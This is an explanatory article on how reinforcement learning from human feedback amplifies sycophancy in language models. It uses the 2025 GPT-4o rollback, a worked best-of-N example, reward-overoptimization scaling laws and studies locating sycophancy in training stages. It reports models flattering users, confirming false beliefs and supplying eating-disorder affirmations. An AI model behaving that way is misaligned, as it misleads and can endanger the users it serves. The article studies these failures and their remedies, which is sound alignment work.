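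OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Outsiders confirmed the behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, retells a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Such anecdotes don't show how often the model did this. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the explanation by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI did not publish such a comparison. The commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* called OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin" and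 noted that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update. The update may therefore have worsened an existing tendency.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a user states a false belief and asks for comments. An SFT model corrects the user in 80% of its answers and agrees in 20%. In both kinds of answer, writing quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The reward model measures writing quality perfectly but adds 1 point for agreement, whereas confirming a false belief makes an answer 3 points worse for the user. The reward model would score a random agreeing answer above a random correction about 60% of the time, which looks like a mild bias.

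Now let the developer sample $N$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Only agreeing answers can score above 10, and 2% of all samples do. If any of the $N$ answers scores above 10, an agreeing answer wins. Otherwise, an agreeing answer wins about a fifth of the time. For more than a few samples,

$$P(\text{agree}) \approx (1 - 0.98^N) + 0.2 \times 0.98^N.$$

| Answers sampled | Agreeing answer chosen | Average reward score | Average value to the user |
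|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 26% | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 42% | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| 64 | 78% | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| 256 | over 99% | 10.8 | 6.8 |

Even with 256 samples, the user gets a more valuable answer on average than the SFT model would give, because the writing is much better. But the answer almost always confirms the false belief. If the judge scored answers the way the user should value them, the average value would be nearly 10 with the same samples.

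Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In this example, it multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to about 40% when $\beta = 1$ and to 93% when $\beta = 0.25$.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result. If $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, the RLHF optimum changes that share by

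$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over agreeing and correcting answers. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief will hardly change, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. When $\beta$ is small, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can also outweigh a reward model's average preference for corrections.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the researchers chose the highest-scoring answer from more and more samples, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

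### Where the bias comes from

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in human judgements. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogues mentioned earlier, in terms of 23 features, then used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Any single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, and the annotators also rewarded truthfulness. The bias was therefore modest, but the example above shows that optimisation can greatly amplify such a bias.

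Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. They chose persuasive sycophantic answers to common misconceptions by taking the best of 4,096 samples. The reward model scored these answers above brief corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

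Users' own ratings may be more biased than annotators' judgements, because a ChatGPT user whose question rests on a misconception also holds that misconception when rating the answer, while an annotator may not share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. They didn't test this, but it fits OpenAI's suspicion of the thumbs signal.

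### When the score rises and quality falls

The last column of the table rises and then falls, while the reward score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It had also appeared when OpenAI weakened the KL penalty in its Reddit study. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones.

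Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The score from the stand-in annotator closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-$N$ formula peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted it to results with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

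Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted DPO and related methods, which don't use one, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

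Gao and colleagues' experiments cover only one of the two errors in the GPT-4o case. Their small reward models failed to predict which answers the large one would score higher, and more data helped. But if users prefer flattery, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will also reward flattery, and more ratings of the same kind won't help.

### Less varied answers

Optimising a reward can also make a model's answers more alike. Suppose a model is equally likely to use any of ten phrasings that readers like equally, but the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher than the rest. With $\beta = 0.05$, that phrasing becomes about 400 times as likely as each of the others and appears in 98% of the answers. SFT on varied demonstrations would keep all ten phrasings.

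In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike those in training, but reduced the variety of the outputs. This makes RLHF a worse choice for a user who wants twenty ideas for a story, though it may be a better one for someone who wants a single reliable summary.

SFT also affects how varied a model's output is. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in complete answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Developers can recover some of the lost variety by rewarding novelty. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this raised diversity scores by about 17% for Gemma 2B and 6% for Gemma 7B compared with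 ordinary RLHF.

### Whether SFT alone would avoid sycophancy

A developer who distrusts human approval as a training signal may not avoid sycophancy by stopping after SFT. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) later traced the behaviour through 13 versions of open models, mostly from 2024 and with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

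They found two behaviours with different origins. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every base model already moved towards that claim, and moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Pretraining on human text would plausibly teach this, since experts are usually more reliable.

The other behaviour was giving up a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model, and the behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT version did this most often, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew through SFT, DPO and the final stage.

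SFT therefore doesn't avoid sycophancy, and in these models it seems to have introduced one form of it. Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training was responsible. Perhaps the demonstrations contain many conversations in which the assistant apologises after the user rightly corrects it, and a model that copies them learns to apologise even when the user is wrong. Demonstrations written by an already sycophantic model would pass the habit on more directly.

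SFT can also reduce sycophancy. Researchers at Google did this in 2023 by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which the correct answer did not depend on the user's opinion. As with LIMA's safety problems, though, the developer has to notice the weakness first.

### Remedies

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not produce better answers at any given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. If the reward favours flattery, a stronger penalty reduces both the flattery and the useful changes.

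Changing how answers are scored addresses the cause more directly. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Selecting the highest-scoring of many samples then produced less sycophantic answers than selecting with the ordinary reward model. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer from 4,096 samples about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth. The ideal reward model could still choose only among answers that the language model had written.

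Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing is

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\; \beta \log(m_1/m_0)\}.$$

In the example above, this equals 1, the reward model's bonus for agreement. The paper cites earlier work in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy, but does not test its own version. Using this version requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

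*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, and that rules about what a model must not do would work better. The Tülu 3 result counts against the strong form of the first claim, because DPO made the model less likely to give way. Written rules also have to affect training or release decisions, and OpenAI's rules did not affect them enough in April 2025.

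After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. It announced these changes before there were results to show whether they worked. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't show which change in training caused the drop.

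Many tests count how often a model changes its answer, but Yao and colleagues show that this measure does not separate how strongly a claim influences the model from how firmly the model held its answer. A model whose preferred answer leads the alternative by 1 will switch if the user's claim shifts the balance by 1.5. If training raises the lead to 4 and the shift to 3, the model keeps its answer, although the claim now influences it twice as much. Such a model would pass the test but would be harder to correct when it was wrong.

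Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers rarely ask people whether they perceive a model's answers as sycophantic. OpenAI also planned to let more users try models and comment on them before release. Users in the April trial had liked the update, so a larger trial will help only if it measures more than users' immediate approval.
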